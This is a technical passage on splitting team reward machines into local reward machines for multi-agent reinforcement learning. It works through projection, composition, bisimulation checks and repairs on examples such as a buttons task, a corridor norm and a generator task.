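| 2 | $yellow,\ green,\ on_2,\ off_2,\ red$ | $\{u_I\},\ \{u_1\},\ \{u_2,u_4\},\ \{u_3,u_5\},\ \{u_6,u_7\}$ |
| 3 | $green,\ on_3,\ off_3,\ red$ | $\{u_I,u_1\},\ \{u_2,u_3\},\ \{u_4,u_5\},\ \{u_6,u_7\}$ |

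For agent 1, the unread event $green$ connects $u_1$ to $u_2$, and the unread steps on and off the red button connect $u_2$, $u_3$, $u_4$ and $u_5$. All five states merge. The single-successor rule adds nothing, because each of agent 1's own events appears on only one transition of the team machine. The result is a chain:

$$\{u_I\}\xrightarrow{yellow}\{u_1,\dots,u_5\}\xrightarrow{red}\{u_6\}\xrightarrow{goal}\{u_7\}$$

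Agent 1 presses the yellow button, waits to learn that the red button has been pressed, and then goes to the goal. Its teammates may step on and off the red button many times before they stand on it together, but agent 1 should do the same thing throughout, so its machine needs only one state for this period.

Agent 2's machine has a state $\{u_3,u_5\}$, which means that agent 2 is on the red button, with or without agent 3. The machine has a transition on $red$ from this state, although $red$ cannot occur in $u_3$. This is harmless because the environment produces $red$ only when both agents are on the button. The shared event $red$ therefore encodes the need for two agents, so the local machine doesn't have to.

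The same machine shows why a class needs only one completion state to be complete. Agent 2 has nothing left to do after $red$ and does not read $goal$, so $u_6$ and $u_7$ merge. If every state in a class had to be a completion state, $\{u_6,u_7\}$ would not be complete, and agents 2 and 3 could never earn a reward. With the one-state rule, both earn 1 when the red button goes down, before agent 1 reaches the goal.

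A successful run divides like this:

$$\begin{aligned}\xi&=yellow,\ green,\ on_2,\ on_3,\ red,\ goal\\ P_1(\xi)&=yellow,\ red,\ goal\\ P_2(\xi)&=yellow,\ green,\ on_2,\ red\\ P_3(\xi)&=green,\ on_3,\ red\end{aligned}$$

Each projected sequence completes the corresponding local machine. The division also reduces the number of estimates to learn. On the ten-by-ten grid with five actions, the three local machines have 13 states in total and so need $13\times500=6{,}500$ estimates, whereas a central policy needs about two billion.

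### Leaving out the yellow button

Suppose the designer forgets to put $yellow$ into agent 1's set. The event is now unread, so $u_I$ joins the class of the five states after it, and agent 1's machine shrinks to

$$\{u_I,u_1,\dots,u_5\}\xrightarrow{red}\{u_6\}\xrightarrow{goal}\{u_7\}.$$

Agent 1 now earns its reward by waiting for the red button to be pressed and then walking to the goal. Neary and colleagues point out that its task no longer requires it to press the yellow button, which must be pressed before agent 2 can cross the yellow region. If agent 1 doesn't press it, the team waits forever, even though agent 1 is doing what its machine rewards.

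The three machines are consistent with the team task, however. Agent 2's machine cannot leave its initial state without $yellow$, so any event sequence that completes all three local machines includes the yellow button. The mistake is that agent 2 is the only agent whose machine includes $yellow$, and it cannot cause that event. A check on event sequences alone would miss this, because an automaton does not specify which agents can cause which events.

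Neary and colleagues rule out this case with a separate condition on the labelling function, given in the supplement to their paper. Whenever an event is not occurring, at least one agent that reads it must be able to tell that it is not from its own position and machine state. Agent 1 can tell that nobody is pressing the yellow button because it knows it is standing elsewhere, but agent 2 cannot because it doesn't know whether agent 1 is on the button. For a norm, the practical advice is to assign each event to the agent that causes it before considering which other agents need to know about it.

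### How the corridor norm collapses

The corridor norm, which allows only one of two agents inside at a time, seems to fit that advice. Agent 1 reads $in_1$ and $out_1$, and agent 2 reads $in_2$ and $out_2$, so each reads exactly what it causes. The form of agent 1's local machine then depends on how the designer encoded a breach.

Encoding A has no transition for a breach. Agent 1 does not read $in_2$ and $out_2$, the events that connect *free* and *2-inside*, so those two states merge. No other states merge, because $in_1$ has a transition only from *free* and $out_1$ only from *1-inside*. The local machine has two states, $\{\text{free},\text{2-inside}\}$ and $\{\text{1-inside}\}$, and moves between them as agent 1 goes in and out.

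Encoding B sends a breach to a violation state $v$ with no way out. The unread $in_2$ now also connects *1-inside* to $v$, so the projection again has two states, $\{\text{free},\text{2-inside}\}$ and $\{\text{1-inside},v\}$. These already satisfy the single-successor rule, because $in_1$ leads from the first state to *1-inside* if the corridor was free and to $v$ if agent 2 was there, and both belong to the second state.

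Encoding C differs from B only in that $v$ has a loop for every event. The derivation goes:

1. $\delta(\text{free},in_2)=\text{2-inside}$ and agent 1 does not read $in_2$, so $\text{free}\sim_1\text{2-inside}$.
2. $\delta(\text{1-inside},in_2)=v$ and agent 1 does not read $in_2$, so $\text{1-inside}\sim_1 v$.
3. $\delta(\text{1-inside},out_1)=\text{free}$ and $\delta(v,out_1)=v$. Agent 1 does read $out_1$, and line 2 has merged the two starting states, so the two end states must merge: $\text{free}\sim_1 v$.
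4. By transitivity, $\text{2-inside}\sim_1\text{free}\sim_1 v\sim_1\text{1-inside}$.

All four states have now merged into one, with a loop for $in_1$ and another for $out_1$, so the local machine accepts every sequence of agent 1's events. By symmetry, the same happens to agent 2's machine.

Agent 1's machine loses a state because of one of the four loops, $\delta(v,out_1)=v$. Without it, line 3 would not apply, and the machine would keep two states even with the other three loops in place. This is awkward because the loop seems harmless. It only records that the team cannot undo a breach by leaving the corridor, and the team machine goes through the same states with or without it.

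The collapse depends on the single-successor rule, which older work on dividing automata did not use. Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata*, merge only the states that unread events connect. Under their projection, encoding C keeps the classes $\{\text{free},\text{2-inside}\}$ and $\{\text{1-inside},v\}$, and $out_1$ leads from the second to either of the two. The local automaton is nondeterministic because agent 1, once it has been inside, cannot tell whether a breach has happened. One of their conditions for a valid division is that both branches allow the same further events. That condition fails here, which reveals the problem, because $out_1$ can follow in one branch but not in the other. A reward machine needs a definite next state, because the agent looks up its value estimates by that state. Neary and colleagues therefore merge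 the two classes, which makes the machine deterministic but leaves it with no content.

A and B do not preserve the norm. Their two-state machines require only that agent 1 alternate between entering and leaving, starting with entering, which the corridor's walls already guarantee. Neither machine distinguishes entering a free corridor from entering while agent 2 is inside. No local machine built from these events could, because the lawful sequence $in_1$ and the breach $in_2,in_1$ have the same projection for agent 1.

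Projection also drops the negative output on entering $v$, because a local machine as defined above outputs only 0 or 1. Extending the definition to allow negative outputs would create a conflict in encoding B. The move from *free* to *1-inside* should carry no penalty and the move from *2-inside* to $v$ should carry a penalty of, say, 5, but projection merges them into one move from $\{\text{free},\text{2-inside}\}$ to $\{\text{1-inside},v\}$. That move has a single output, so agent 1 is penalised either every time it enters or never.

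The encoding with a fallback rule, in which whoever entered last must leave first, fares better than C. It has two breach states, *both, 1 last* and *both, 2 last*, and transitions out of them. Projected onto agent 1, it gives the classes

$$\{\text{free},\ \text{2-inside}\}\quad\text{and}\quad\{\text{1-inside},\ \text{both, 1 last},\ \text{both, 2 last}\}$$

which mean "agent 1 is outside" and "agent 1 is inside". There is no collapse, because $out_1$ puts agent 1 outside from every state of the second class. The local machine also stays in step with the team machine after a breach, which it does not under B. There, once agent 2 has walked in on agent 1 and agent 1 has left, the team machine is stuck in $v$ while agent 1's machine has moved on to $\{\text{free},\text{2-inside}\}$. The local machine still cannot tell a lawful entry from an unlawful one, but at least it is right about where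 agent 1 is.

### When a breach merges with success

In the corridor, the violation state merged with lawful states. It can also merge with a completed one, and then the agent earns a reward for the breach. This happens in the generator task of Corazza and colleagues, where starting the generator ($g$) before anyone has closed the pipe ($p$) leads to an unsafe state. Agent 1 has to close the pipe and unlock a door ($d$), in either order, and agent 2 then goes through the door to the generator. Call the initial state $u_0$ and the state with the pipe closed and the door still locked $u_1$. The transitions are

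$$\begin{aligned}&\delta(u_0,p)=u_1,\quad \delta(u_0,d)=u_2,\quad \delta(u_1,d)=u_3,\quad \delta(u_2,p)=u_3,\\ &\delta(u_2,g)=u_4\ \text{(unsafe)},\quad \delta(u_3,g)=u_5\ \text{(complete)}.\end{aligned}$$

Agent 2 reads $d$ and $g$ but not $p$. The pipe event connects $u_0$ to $u_1$ and $u_2$ to $u_3$, so those pairs merge. The event $g$ leads from $u_2$ to the unsafe state and from $u_3$ to the completed one, so the single-successor rule merges those two states as well. The class $\{u_4,u_5\}$ contains a completion state, so it counts as complete. Agent 2 therefore earns a reward of 1 for going through the door and starting the generator, whether or not there is a flood.

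Agent 1 reads $p$ and $d$, and its machine requires both. Corazza and colleagues give the sequence $d,g,p$ as a case where both local machines output 1 but the team machine outputs 0. Agent 1 reads $d,p$ and agent 2 reads $d,g$, so each local machine completes its part. The team machine enters the unsafe state at $g$ and stays there when $p$ occurs, because it has no transition for $p$ from that state, while agent 1's machine moves to a completed state.

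The encoding of the breach also affects the projection. In Corazza and colleagues' machine, the unsafe state has no exits, like $v$ in encoding B. Suppose a designer adds a loop for every event, as in encoding C. Agent 1 does not read $g$, so its projection merges $u_2$ with $u_4$ and $u_3$ with $u_5$. The event $p$ leads from $u_2$ to $u_3$ but from $u_4$ back to $u_4$, so $u_3$ and $u_4$ must also merge. All four states then form one class, which counts as complete because it contains $u_5$. Agent 1's machine enters that class directly from $u_0$ on $d$. The loops do not change which sequences the team machine rewards, but agent 1 now earns its full reward for unlocking the door and has no reason to close the pipe.

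## When local compliance guarantees collective compliance

In the generator task, both agents can earn their full reward while the team machine outputs 0. Before training, a designer can check whether a division of the task allows this by recombining the local machines and testing whether the result is equivalent to the team machine. If it is, the team complies exactly when every agent does, as Neary and colleagues prove in Theorem 1. The theorem depends on precise definitions of "recombining" and "equivalent".

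### Running the local machines side by side

The parallel composition of two local machines, $\mathcal R_1\parallel\mathcal R_2$, is a single machine that keeps track of both. Its states are pairs $(u_1,u_2)$, it starts in the pair of initial states, and it reads every event in $\Sigma_1\cup\Sigma_2$. It has a transition for an event $e$ exactly when every local machine that reads $e$ has one in its present state. The transition leads to the pair $(u_1',u_2')$, where

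$$u_i'=\begin{cases}\delta_i(u_i,e) & \text{if agent } i \text{ reads } e,\\ u_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

A shared event moves both machines or neither, as synchronisation requires. An event that only one agent reads moves only that agent's machine. A pair of states is complete when both states are, so $F_p=F_1\times F_2$, and the composition outputs 1 when it enters $F_p$ from outside. With more than two agents, the designer composes the machines one after another, and the order makes no difference.

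In the buttons task, the three local machines have four, five and four states, so their composition has 80. Only eight of these are reachable, and they correspond one to one to the eight states of the team machine. Shared events such as $red$ keep the others out of reach. All three agents read $red$, so the composition has a transition for it only where all three local machines do. Agent 1's machine has one as soon as the yellow button is down, and agent 2's machine has one even when agent 2 is alone on the red button, but agent 3's machine has none until agent 3 is on the button too.

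### When two machines are equivalent

Take the team machine $\mathcal R$ and the composition $\mathcal R_p$, which read the same events. They are bisimilar if we can match states $u$ of $\mathcal R$ with states $x$ of $\mathcal R_p$ so that:

- the two initial states match;
- if $u$ matches $x$, then $u$ is a completion state exactly when $x$ is;
- if $u$ matches $x$ and either of them has a transition for an event $e$, then the other has one too, and the two states that follow also match.

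A team machine is decomposable when it is bisimilar to the composition of its local machines. The team machine and the composition can have different numbers of states, since one state in either may match several in the other.

In general, two automata can allow the same event sequences without being bisimilar, because a nondeterministic automaton can take a wrong branch and get stuck partway through a sequence it allows. *Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems* (2011) points out that even a deterministic task automaton can have nondeterministic projections, but that bisimilarity and allowing the same sequences coincide when every local automaton is equivalent to a deterministic one. The single-successor rule makes all local reward machines deterministic, so "decomposable" here means that the team machine and the composition allow the same sequences and complete on the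 same ones.

Karimadini and Lin prove that the composition of the local machines can always follow the team machine. When an event moves the team machine from $u$ to $u'$, every local machine that reads the event moves from $[u]_i$ to $[u']_i$, and every other local machine stays in the same state because $u$ and $u'$ are in the same class for it. If $u'$ is a completion state, so is each $[u']_i$. Dividing a norm therefore never makes it stricter, but it can make it laxer, because every local machine may accept a sequence that the team machine rejects.

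### The theorem

Suppose that $\mathcal R$ is bisimilar to $\mathcal R_1\parallel\dots\parallel\mathcal R_N$. Then for every event sequence $\xi$,

$$\mathcal R(\xi)=1\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathcal R_i(P_i(\xi))=1\ \text{ for all } i=1,\dots,N.$$

The team machine and the composition start in matching states. If they are in matching states after some number of events, the next event either takes both to matching states or neither has a transition for it. By induction, they still match at the end of $\xi$, so one has completed exactly when the other has. The $i$-th member of the composition's state changes only on events in $\Sigma_i$, and changes as $\mathcal R_i$ would, so after $\xi$ it is the state that $\mathcal R_i$ reaches on $P_i(\xi)$. The composition has completed exactly when all its members have.

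The last part of this argument depends on what happens when a machine has no transition for an event. Under the usual convention for reward machines, it ignores the event and stays where it is. Suppose the following sequence occurred in the buttons task:

$$yellow,\ red,\ goal,\ green,\ on_2,\ on_3,\ red$$

On the sequence $yellow, red, goal, red$, the team machine ignores the first $red$. So does the composition, because agents 2 and 3 have no transition for it yet. Agent 1's machine, running by itself, takes the first $red$ and completes at $goal$. The other two local machines ignore the first $red$ and complete at the second. All three output 1, but the team machine ends in $u_6$, one step short of completion, and outputs 0.

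The theorem does hold if an event without a transition ends the run with output 0. It also holds under Corazza and colleagues' definition of composition, which lets a machine move alone on a shared event when the others have no transition for it. This definition fits the convention of ignoring events without a transition, but it gives the composition an early transition for $red$ that the team machine lacks, so the buttons machine is no longer decomposable. The choice doesn't matter in practice in the buttons task, because an early $red$ can't occur there, but for a norm with missing transitions the designer has to choose a convention before relying on the theorem.

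### Running the check

Neary and colleagues suggest building the composition and applying the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, a standard way to compare two automata:

1. Start a list with the pair of initial states, one from each machine.
2. Take a pair from the list. If one state is complete and the other is not, or if only one of them has a transition for some event, stop: the machines are not bisimilar.
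3. Otherwise, follow each event from both states and add the resulting pair, unless the pairs found so far already imply that the two states match.
4. If the list runs out, the machines are bisimilar.

When the algorithm stops at a mismatch, the designer can see from the events that led to it how the division goes wrong. The running time is $O(|\Sigma|(|U|+|U_p|))$, where $U_p$ is the set of states of the composition. For the buttons task, this is roughly $8\times(8+80)=704$ operations. However, $|U_p|$ can become very large because the state counts of the local machines multiply. Ten agents with five states each give a composition of up to $5^{10}$ states, nearly ten million.

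The check compares only transitions and completion states, so it can approve a division whose local machines no longer distinguish lawful states from the violation state. In encoding C of the corridor norm, every event loops at the violation state. If we add loops to the lawful states until every event has a transition in every state, each agent's local machine collapses to a single state. Their composition also has a single state, which loops on all four events. It is bisimilar to the team machine because every event is always possible in both and neither ever completes. The theorem holds for this division only because every machine always outputs 0.

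The check is worth running only if compliance and breach differ in something it compares, and they do once the designer adds an end-of-shift event.

### When one agent finishes before the others

As Neary and colleagues print it, the theorem has a further clause: otherwise, $\mathcal R(\xi)=0$ and $\mathcal R_i(P_i(\xi))=0$ for every agent. The clause is too strong, and their own buttons task refutes it. Let the sequence stop when the red button goes down:

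$$\begin{aligned}\xi&=yellow,\ green,\ on_2,\ on_3,\ red & \mathcal R(\xi)&=0\\ P_1(\xi)&=yellow,\ red & \mathcal R_1(P_1(\xi))&=0\\ P_2(\xi)&=yellow,\ green,\ on_2,\ red & \mathcal R_2(P_2(\xi))&=1\\ P_3(\xi)&=green,\ on_3,\ red & \mathcal R_3(P_3(\xi))&=1\end{aligned}$$

Agents 2 and 3 have finished, but the team has not, because agent 1 still has to walk to the goal. The proof shows only that the team machine outputs 1 exactly when all the local machines do. It doesn't establish the clause, because it leaves open how many local machines output 0 when the team fails. Corazza and colleagues state the theorem without the clause, and nothing important depends on it. Neary and colleagues later use the individual agents' chances of success to bound the team's chance. If the clause were true, these chances would all be equal and no bound would be needed.

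The clause matters for tracing a team's failure to an agent. If it were true, every local machine would output 0 whenever the team failed, so the outputs would never distinguish one agent from another. Without it, if agent 1 wanders off after the red button is pressed, the outputs are 0, 1 and 1, which correctly single out agent 1.

When a team fails under a decomposable machine, at least one agent's local machine outputs 0, but that agent need not be at fault. If agent 3 never steps on the red button, all three local machines output 0, even though agents 1 and 2 have done everything they can. The next event required to advance each local machine is better evidence of who is at fault. For agents 1 and 2 that event is $red$, which neither can bring about alone. For agent 3 it is $on_3$, which is entirely up to agent 3.

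If the team machine is not decomposable, this kind of tracing can fail. When Ben set the alarm before Ana locked the door, both had followed their own rules, so neither agent's record contained a failure.

### Two norms that fail the check

For the corridor norm, we use encoding B, in which the violation state $v$ has no exits. We add an event $end$ that both agents read and that leads from each lawful state to a completion state. Agent 1's local machine then has three states: outside, inside and done. The events $in_1$ and $out_1$ move it between outside and inside, and $end$ takes it from either state to done. Agent 2's machine has the same form.

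The two machines share only $end$, so neither restricts the other until the shift is over. The composition can therefore reach a state in which both agents are inside. Suppose agent 1 enters, agent 2 follows, and the shift ends. The team machine goes from *free* to *1-inside* to $v$ and stops there, since $v$ has no transition for $end$. The composition has one, from (inside, inside) to (done, done). Each agent went in once and finished its shift, so each earns a reward of 1 even though together they broke the norm.

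The generator task has a shared event, the door event $d$, in the middle of the task, but that does not save it. On the counterexample that Corazza and colleagues give, $d,g,p$ (door, generator, pipe), the three machines run as follows:

| Event | Team machine | Agent 1's machine | Agent 2's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | $u_0$ | $\{u_0\}$ | $\{u_0,u_1\}$ |
| $d$ | $u_2$ | $\{u_2,u_4\}$ | $\{u_2,u_3\}$ |
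| $g$ | $u_4$ (unsafe) | $\{u_2,u_4\}$ | $\{u_4,u_5\}$ (complete) |
| $p$ | $u_4$ (no transition) | $\{u_3,u_5\}$ (complete) | $\{u_4,u_5\}$ (complete) |

Two merged classes are responsible. Agent 2's class $\{u_4,u_5\}$ rewards the breach. Agent 1's class $\{u_2,u_4\}$ joins the unsafe state to the state before it, so agent 1's machine still has a transition for $p$ after the breach, and agent 1 gets its reward even if it closes the pipe too late. The check stops after $g$, where the composition has a transition for $p$ and the team machine does not. In the grid that Corazza and colleagues use, a one-way ramp stops agent 1 from returning to the pipe after it unlocks the door, and their repair relies on this.

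### A test by hand

Both failures involve a pair of events that no agent can put in order. In the generator task, only agent 1 reads $p$ and only agent 2 reads $g$, but the norm depends on which comes first. This suggests a test that needs no composition:

*If two events are possible in the same state of the team machine and no agent reads both, then both orders must be possible, and they must lead to equivalent states.*

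An event is possible in a state if the state has a transition for it. Two states are equivalent if the same sequences of events are possible from both and the same sequences are complete from both.

To see why a decomposable machine has to pass, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be possible in $u$, and let $x$ be the matching state of the composition, where both events are also possible. No agent reads both events, so they move disjoint sets of local machines. After $e_1$, the machines that read $e_2$ have not moved, so $e_2$ is still possible, and the same holds with the events swapped. Each local machine makes the same move in either order, so both orders take the composition to the same state. The team machine has to match the composition after either order, so both orders are possible in $u$, and the two resulting states are equivalent because they match the same state of the composition.

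The generator machine fails in $u_2$, the state in which the door is unlocked and the pipe is still open. The order $p,g$ leads to completion, but after $g$ there is no transition for $p$. The corridor machine fails in *1-inside*. If agent 1 leaves and agent 2 then enters, the handover is lawful. If agent 2 enters first, the machine goes to $v$, where $out_1$ has no transition. Under encoding A, which has no violation state, the machine fails earlier, in *free*, because $in_2$ is not possible after $in_1$.

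### Both or neither

Passing the test does not prove that a machine is decomposable. Suppose two agents may each sign a contract before a clerk closes the file, and the norm requires that both sign or neither does. Let $a$ be "agent 1 signs", $b$ "agent 2 signs" and $c$ "the file closes". The compliant sequences are $c$, $abc$ and $bac$. Agent 1 observes $a$ and $c$, and agent 2 observes $b$ and $c$.

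The team machine has five states: *none*, *1-signed*, *2-signed*, *both* and the completion state, *closed*. The event $c$ leads to *closed* from *none* and *both*, but has no transition from *1-signed* or *2-signed*. Only the pair $a$ and $b$ in *none* needs testing, because some agent reads both events in every other pair possible there, and no other state allows more than one event. The two events can occur in either order and lead to *both* either way, so the machine passes.

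Now project it onto agent 1. The unread event $b$ merges *none* with *2-signed*, and *1-signed* with *both*, which gives the classes

$$\{\textit{none},\ \textit{2-signed}\},\qquad\{\textit{1-signed},\ \textit{both}\},\qquad\{\textit{closed}\}.$$

In agent 1's machine, the event $a$ leads from the class where agent 1 has not signed to the class where it has signed, and $c$ leads from either class to $\{\textit{closed}\}$. Agent 1's machine therefore accepts $c$ and $ac$, and by symmetry agent 2's machine accepts $c$ and $bc$. If the file closes after only agent 1 has signed, agent 1's projected sequence is $ac$ and agent 2's is $c$. Both local machines output 1, but the team machine rejects the full sequence.

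Both agents read $c$ and synchronise on it, so it moves both machines at the same time. The machines can still allow $c$ on the basis of different histories. Agent 1's machine allows it because both partners may have signed, and agent 2's machine allows it because it may be that neither has. Each machine's run is consistent with some compliant sequence, but not with the same one.

### The full conditions

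To rule out such cases, a set of conditions has to look at what happens when two different histories meet at a shared event. Karimadini and Lin (2009), in *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, found conditions for two agents that are both necessary and sufficient, and published them in the journal *Automatica* in 2011. Their later work with Karimoddini extends the result to any number of agents. It has four conditions, which they label DC1 to DC4. Here $u$ is any state of the team automaton, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are events, and $s$ and $s'$ are event sequences, possibly empty:

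- **Choice (DC1):** if $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both possible in $u$, then some agent reads both, or $e_1e_2$ and $e_2e_1$ are both possible in $u$.
- **Order (DC2):** if $e_1e_2s$ is possible in $u$, then some agent reads both $e_1$ and $e_2$, or $e_2e_1s$ is possible in $u$ too.
- **Synchronisation (DC3), for two agents:** if $s$ and $s'$ are possible in $u$ and have the same first shared event, then every way of interleaving $P_1(s)$ with $P_2(s')$, synchronised on shared events, is possible in $u$.
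- **Branching (DC4):** if an event leads from one state of a local automaton to two different states, then the same sequences are possible from both.

The choice condition covers part of the hand test and rules out the generator machine and encoding A of the corridor.

Unlike the hand test, the order condition also applies to events that follow one another but are never possible in the same state. The shop rule shows why this is necessary. If the team automaton allows only *lock* and then *alarm*, no state allows both events, so the hand test has nothing to compare. The rule still fails the order condition, because *lock, alarm* is possible at the start but *alarm, lock* is not, and neither Ana nor Ben reads both events.

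The both-or-neither norm fails only the synchronisation condition. The sequences $s=abc$ and $s'=c$ both have $c$ as their first shared event. Agent 1's part of $s$ is $ac$ and agent 2's part of $s'$ is $c$. Synchronising these parts on $c$ gives $ac$, which the team automaton does not allow. Karimadini and Lin give an example of the same kind, in which two new sequences appear although both local automata are deterministic.

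For more than two agents, a more general synchronisation condition applies. The designer builds a small automaton with $s$ and $s'$ as its two branches, projects it onto every agent and composes the projections. Every sequence that the composition allows must be possible in $u$.

The choice, order and synchronisation conditions together ensure that the composition allows no sequence that the team automaton forbids. The branching condition ensures that the composition doesn't block sequences the team automaton allows. In a nondeterministic local automaton, the same event can lead to either of two branches, and if these continue differently, an agent on the wrong branch can block an allowed sequence.

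In 2009, Karimadini and Lin handled larger teams by splitting off one agent at a time and applying the two-agent conditions to that agent and the rest of the team. This method can miss valid divisions. Karimadini and Lin later gave an example of a task that can be divided among three agents at once, but not one agent at a time. The designer can split off any of the agents first, but can't then divide the rest of the task between the remaining two. The conditions for any number of agents don't have this problem.

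### Applying the conditions to reward machines

Karimadini and Lin leave completion states out of their automata, so two automata count as equivalent if the same events are possible at every stage. This is risky for a norm with a violation state. If the shop rule has a state *siren* that follows *alarm, lock*, while *lock, alarm* leads to completion, both orders become possible and nothing can follow either. There are no shared events, and the branching condition holds because Ana and Ben each have only one event to perform. The rule therefore passes all four conditions, even though Ana and Ben can both keep their own rules and set off the siren.

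We can correct this by adding an artificial event *finish*, which every agent reads and which is possible only in completion states. Completion states then differ from other states in the events they allow. For the shop rule, *lock, alarm, finish* is possible but *alarm, lock, finish* is not, so the order condition correctly fails.

The branching condition is stricter than reward machines require. Karimadini and Lin give an example of an automaton that fails only this condition. It has three agents, and agent 1 reads every event. Two branches look the same to agents 2 and 3 until the last event, which only one branch allows, so either agent can end up on the wrong branch and block that event. The single-successor rule instead merges the branches, so agents 2 and 3 always allow the last event. The reward machine is then decomposable because agent 1's machine, a copy of the whole team machine,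 determines whether that event is lawful.

With *finish* added, a reward machine that meets all four conditions is decomposable. A machine that fails the choice, order or synchronisation condition is not decomposable, because the single-successor rule can only add to the sequences that the composition allows. If only the branching condition fails, the designer has to compare the machines directly.

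Checking the conditions does not avoid the cost of large teams. For a team automaton with $|Q|$ states, $|E|$ events and $n$ agents, Karimadini and Lin give these estimates:

| Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Choice condition | $\lvert E\rvert^2\lvert Q\rvert$ |
| Order condition | $\lvert E\rvert^3\lvert Q\rvert^3$ |
| Synchronisation condition | $\lvert Q'\rvert^{2n}\lvert E\rvert^3$ |
| Branching condition | $n\lvert Q\rvert^2\lvert E\rvert$ |
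| Composing and comparing directly | $\lvert Q\rvert^{2n}\lvert E\rvert$ |

Here $|Q'|$ is the total number of states on the two longest branches of the automaton. Karimadini and Lin expect it to be much smaller than $|Q|$ in practice, which would make their conditions faster to check for large teams. The buttons machine is a counterexample, since its two longest branches, one for each order in which agents 2 and 3 can step on the red button, have seven states each, giving $|Q'|=14$ while $|Q|=8$. Direct comparison is also faster for reward machines than the table suggests, because both machines are deterministic and the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm takes time proportional to the number of states, not the number of pairs.

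It makes sense to test choice and order first, since neither test needs more computation as the number of agents grows, and to build the composition only if the machine passes both. Karimadini and Lin value the conditions more as guidance for the designer than as a faster check. If choice or order fails, the test identifies two events whose order matters to the norm but which no single agent reads both of, and the most direct remedy is to let some agent read both.

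## Repairing a norm that does not decompose

The generator task fails the check because no agent reads both closing the pipe ($p$) and starting the generator ($g$). Agent 1 reads $p$ and the door event $d$, and agent 2 reads $d$ and $g$. A designer can give an agent more events to read, add a new signal, rely on facts about the environment, or let the agents exchange more than the names of events. Each of these can make the task pass, but not all of them deter the agent that would commit the breach. Throughout, an event without a transition ends the run with output 0, and the theorem holds under this convention.

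### Reading more events

When the check fails, Neary and colleagues suggest adding events to the local event sets and checking again. Suppose agent 2 also reads $p$. It then reads every event, so no states merge and its local machine is a copy of the team machine. Agent 1's machine is unchanged, with the classes $\{u_0\}$, $\{u_1\}$, $\{u_2,u_4\}$ and $\{u_3,u_5\}$.

The sequence $d,g,p$ no longer earns both agents a reward. After $d$ and $g$, agent 2's machine is in the unsafe state $u_4$, which has no transition for $p$. Agent 1's machine still has a transition for $p$, but $p$ is now a shared event, so the composition has one only where both machines do. Of the composition's $4\times6=24$ states, six are reachable, and each pairs a team state $u$ with agent 1's class $[u]_1$. Only the pair containing $u_5$ is complete, because $u_5$ is the only complete state in agent 2's machine. The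 composition therefore matches the team machine state by state.

Letting the agents read more events can always make the norm decomposable. If one agent reads every event, its machine is the team machine, and the other machines can always follow it. Smaller additions are often enough, and some algorithms search for them.

The extra event should go to the agent whose action the norm restricts. Suppose instead that agent 1 reads $g$, and agent 2 goes back to reading only $d$ and $g$. The check passes again, this time because agent 1's machine is the copy. But agent 2's machine still outputs 1 when agent 2 starts the generator during the flood. The theorem holds because agent 1's output is 0, but agent 2 earns its full reward despite breaching the norm.

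In the corridor, either agent can be the intruder, so each needs to know about the other. In encoding B, a breach leads to a violation state that the machine cannot leave. If we add the end-of-shift event to this encoding and let both agents read every event, each local machine is a copy of the team machine, with five states instead of three, and each agent has to report all its entries and exits to the other.

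Reporting only the entries would not be enough. Agent 1 would not read $out_2$, so *free* and *2-inside* would merge. The event $in_1$ leads from *free* to *1-inside* and from *2-inside* to the violation state, so those two would also merge, leaving agent 1 with the same three states as before. Under encoding A, which leaves breaches undefined, reporting only the entries passes the check. Agent 1's machine has no transition for $in_2$ while agent 1 is inside, so the composition blocks that event. However, the missing transition does not physically prevent agent 2 from entering. If agent 2 does enter, the run ends in agent 1's machine, even though the entry is lawful in agent 2's machine.

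Reading more events therefore requires more communication and larger machines. In the generator task, the increase is modest. Agent 1 has to announce one more event, and agent 2's machine grows from three states to six. On a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, agent 2 would have to learn 3,000 estimates instead of 1,500.

### Passing a token

Instead of reporting everything, the agents in the corridor can use a signal that carries only what the other needs to know. Let $t$ be a new event, "the agent that has just left hands over the token", which both agents read. The team machine becomes a cycle:

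$$c_0\xrightarrow{in_1}c_1\xrightarrow{out_1}c_2\xrightarrow{t}c_3\xrightarrow{in_2}c_4\xrightarrow{out_2}c_5\xrightarrow{t}c_0$$

Agent 1 reads $in_1$, $out_1$ and $t$. The unread events $in_2$ and $out_2$ merge $c_3$, $c_4$ and $c_5$, and the single-successor rule forces no further merging. Agent 2's machine has the same form, so both have four states:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Agent 1:}\quad&\{c_0\}\xrightarrow{in_1}\{c_1\}\xrightarrow{out_1}\{c_2\}\xrightarrow{t}\{c_3,c_4,c_5\}\xrightarrow{t}\{c_0\}\\ \text{Agent 2:}\quad&\{c_0,c_1,c_2\}\xrightarrow{t}\{c_3\}\xrightarrow{in_2}\{c_4\}\xrightarrow{out_2}\{c_5\}\xrightarrow{t}\{c_0,c_1,c_2\}\end{aligned}$$

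The composition has 16 states, but only six are reachable. At the start, agent 2's machine is ready for $t$ but agent 1's is not, so $t$ cannot occur until agent 1 has gone in and come out. After the handover, agent 1's machine is always ready for $t$, so $t$ can occur once agent 2 has come out and its machine is ready too. The six reachable states follow one another exactly as $c_0$ to $c_5$ do, so the cycle is decomposable. If the designer adds the end-of-shift event to all six states, the team machine and the composition each gain one completion state and still match.

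The token works because at least one agent now reads both events in every neighbouring pair in the cycle. Without it, $out_1$ and $in_2$ were neighbours, and no agent read both. With the token $t$ between them, agent 1 reads $out_1$ and $t$, and agent 2 reads $t$ and $in_2$.

The token also lets the designer penalise only the intruder. Agent 2's machine can distinguish lawful entries, which start from $\{c_3\}$, from unlawful ones, using only the token as information about agent 1. The designer can therefore send every unlawful entry to a violation state in agent 2's machine, but has to add that state after projection. A violation state in the team machine would merge with lawful states again, because agent 1 does not read $in_2$.

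However, the cycle is stricter than the original norm, which allows $in_1,out_1,in_1$. Under the cycle, agent 1 can't enter the corridor again until agent 2 has used it. If agent 2 has nothing to do at the other end, either agent 1 has to wait or agent 2 has to make a pointless trip.

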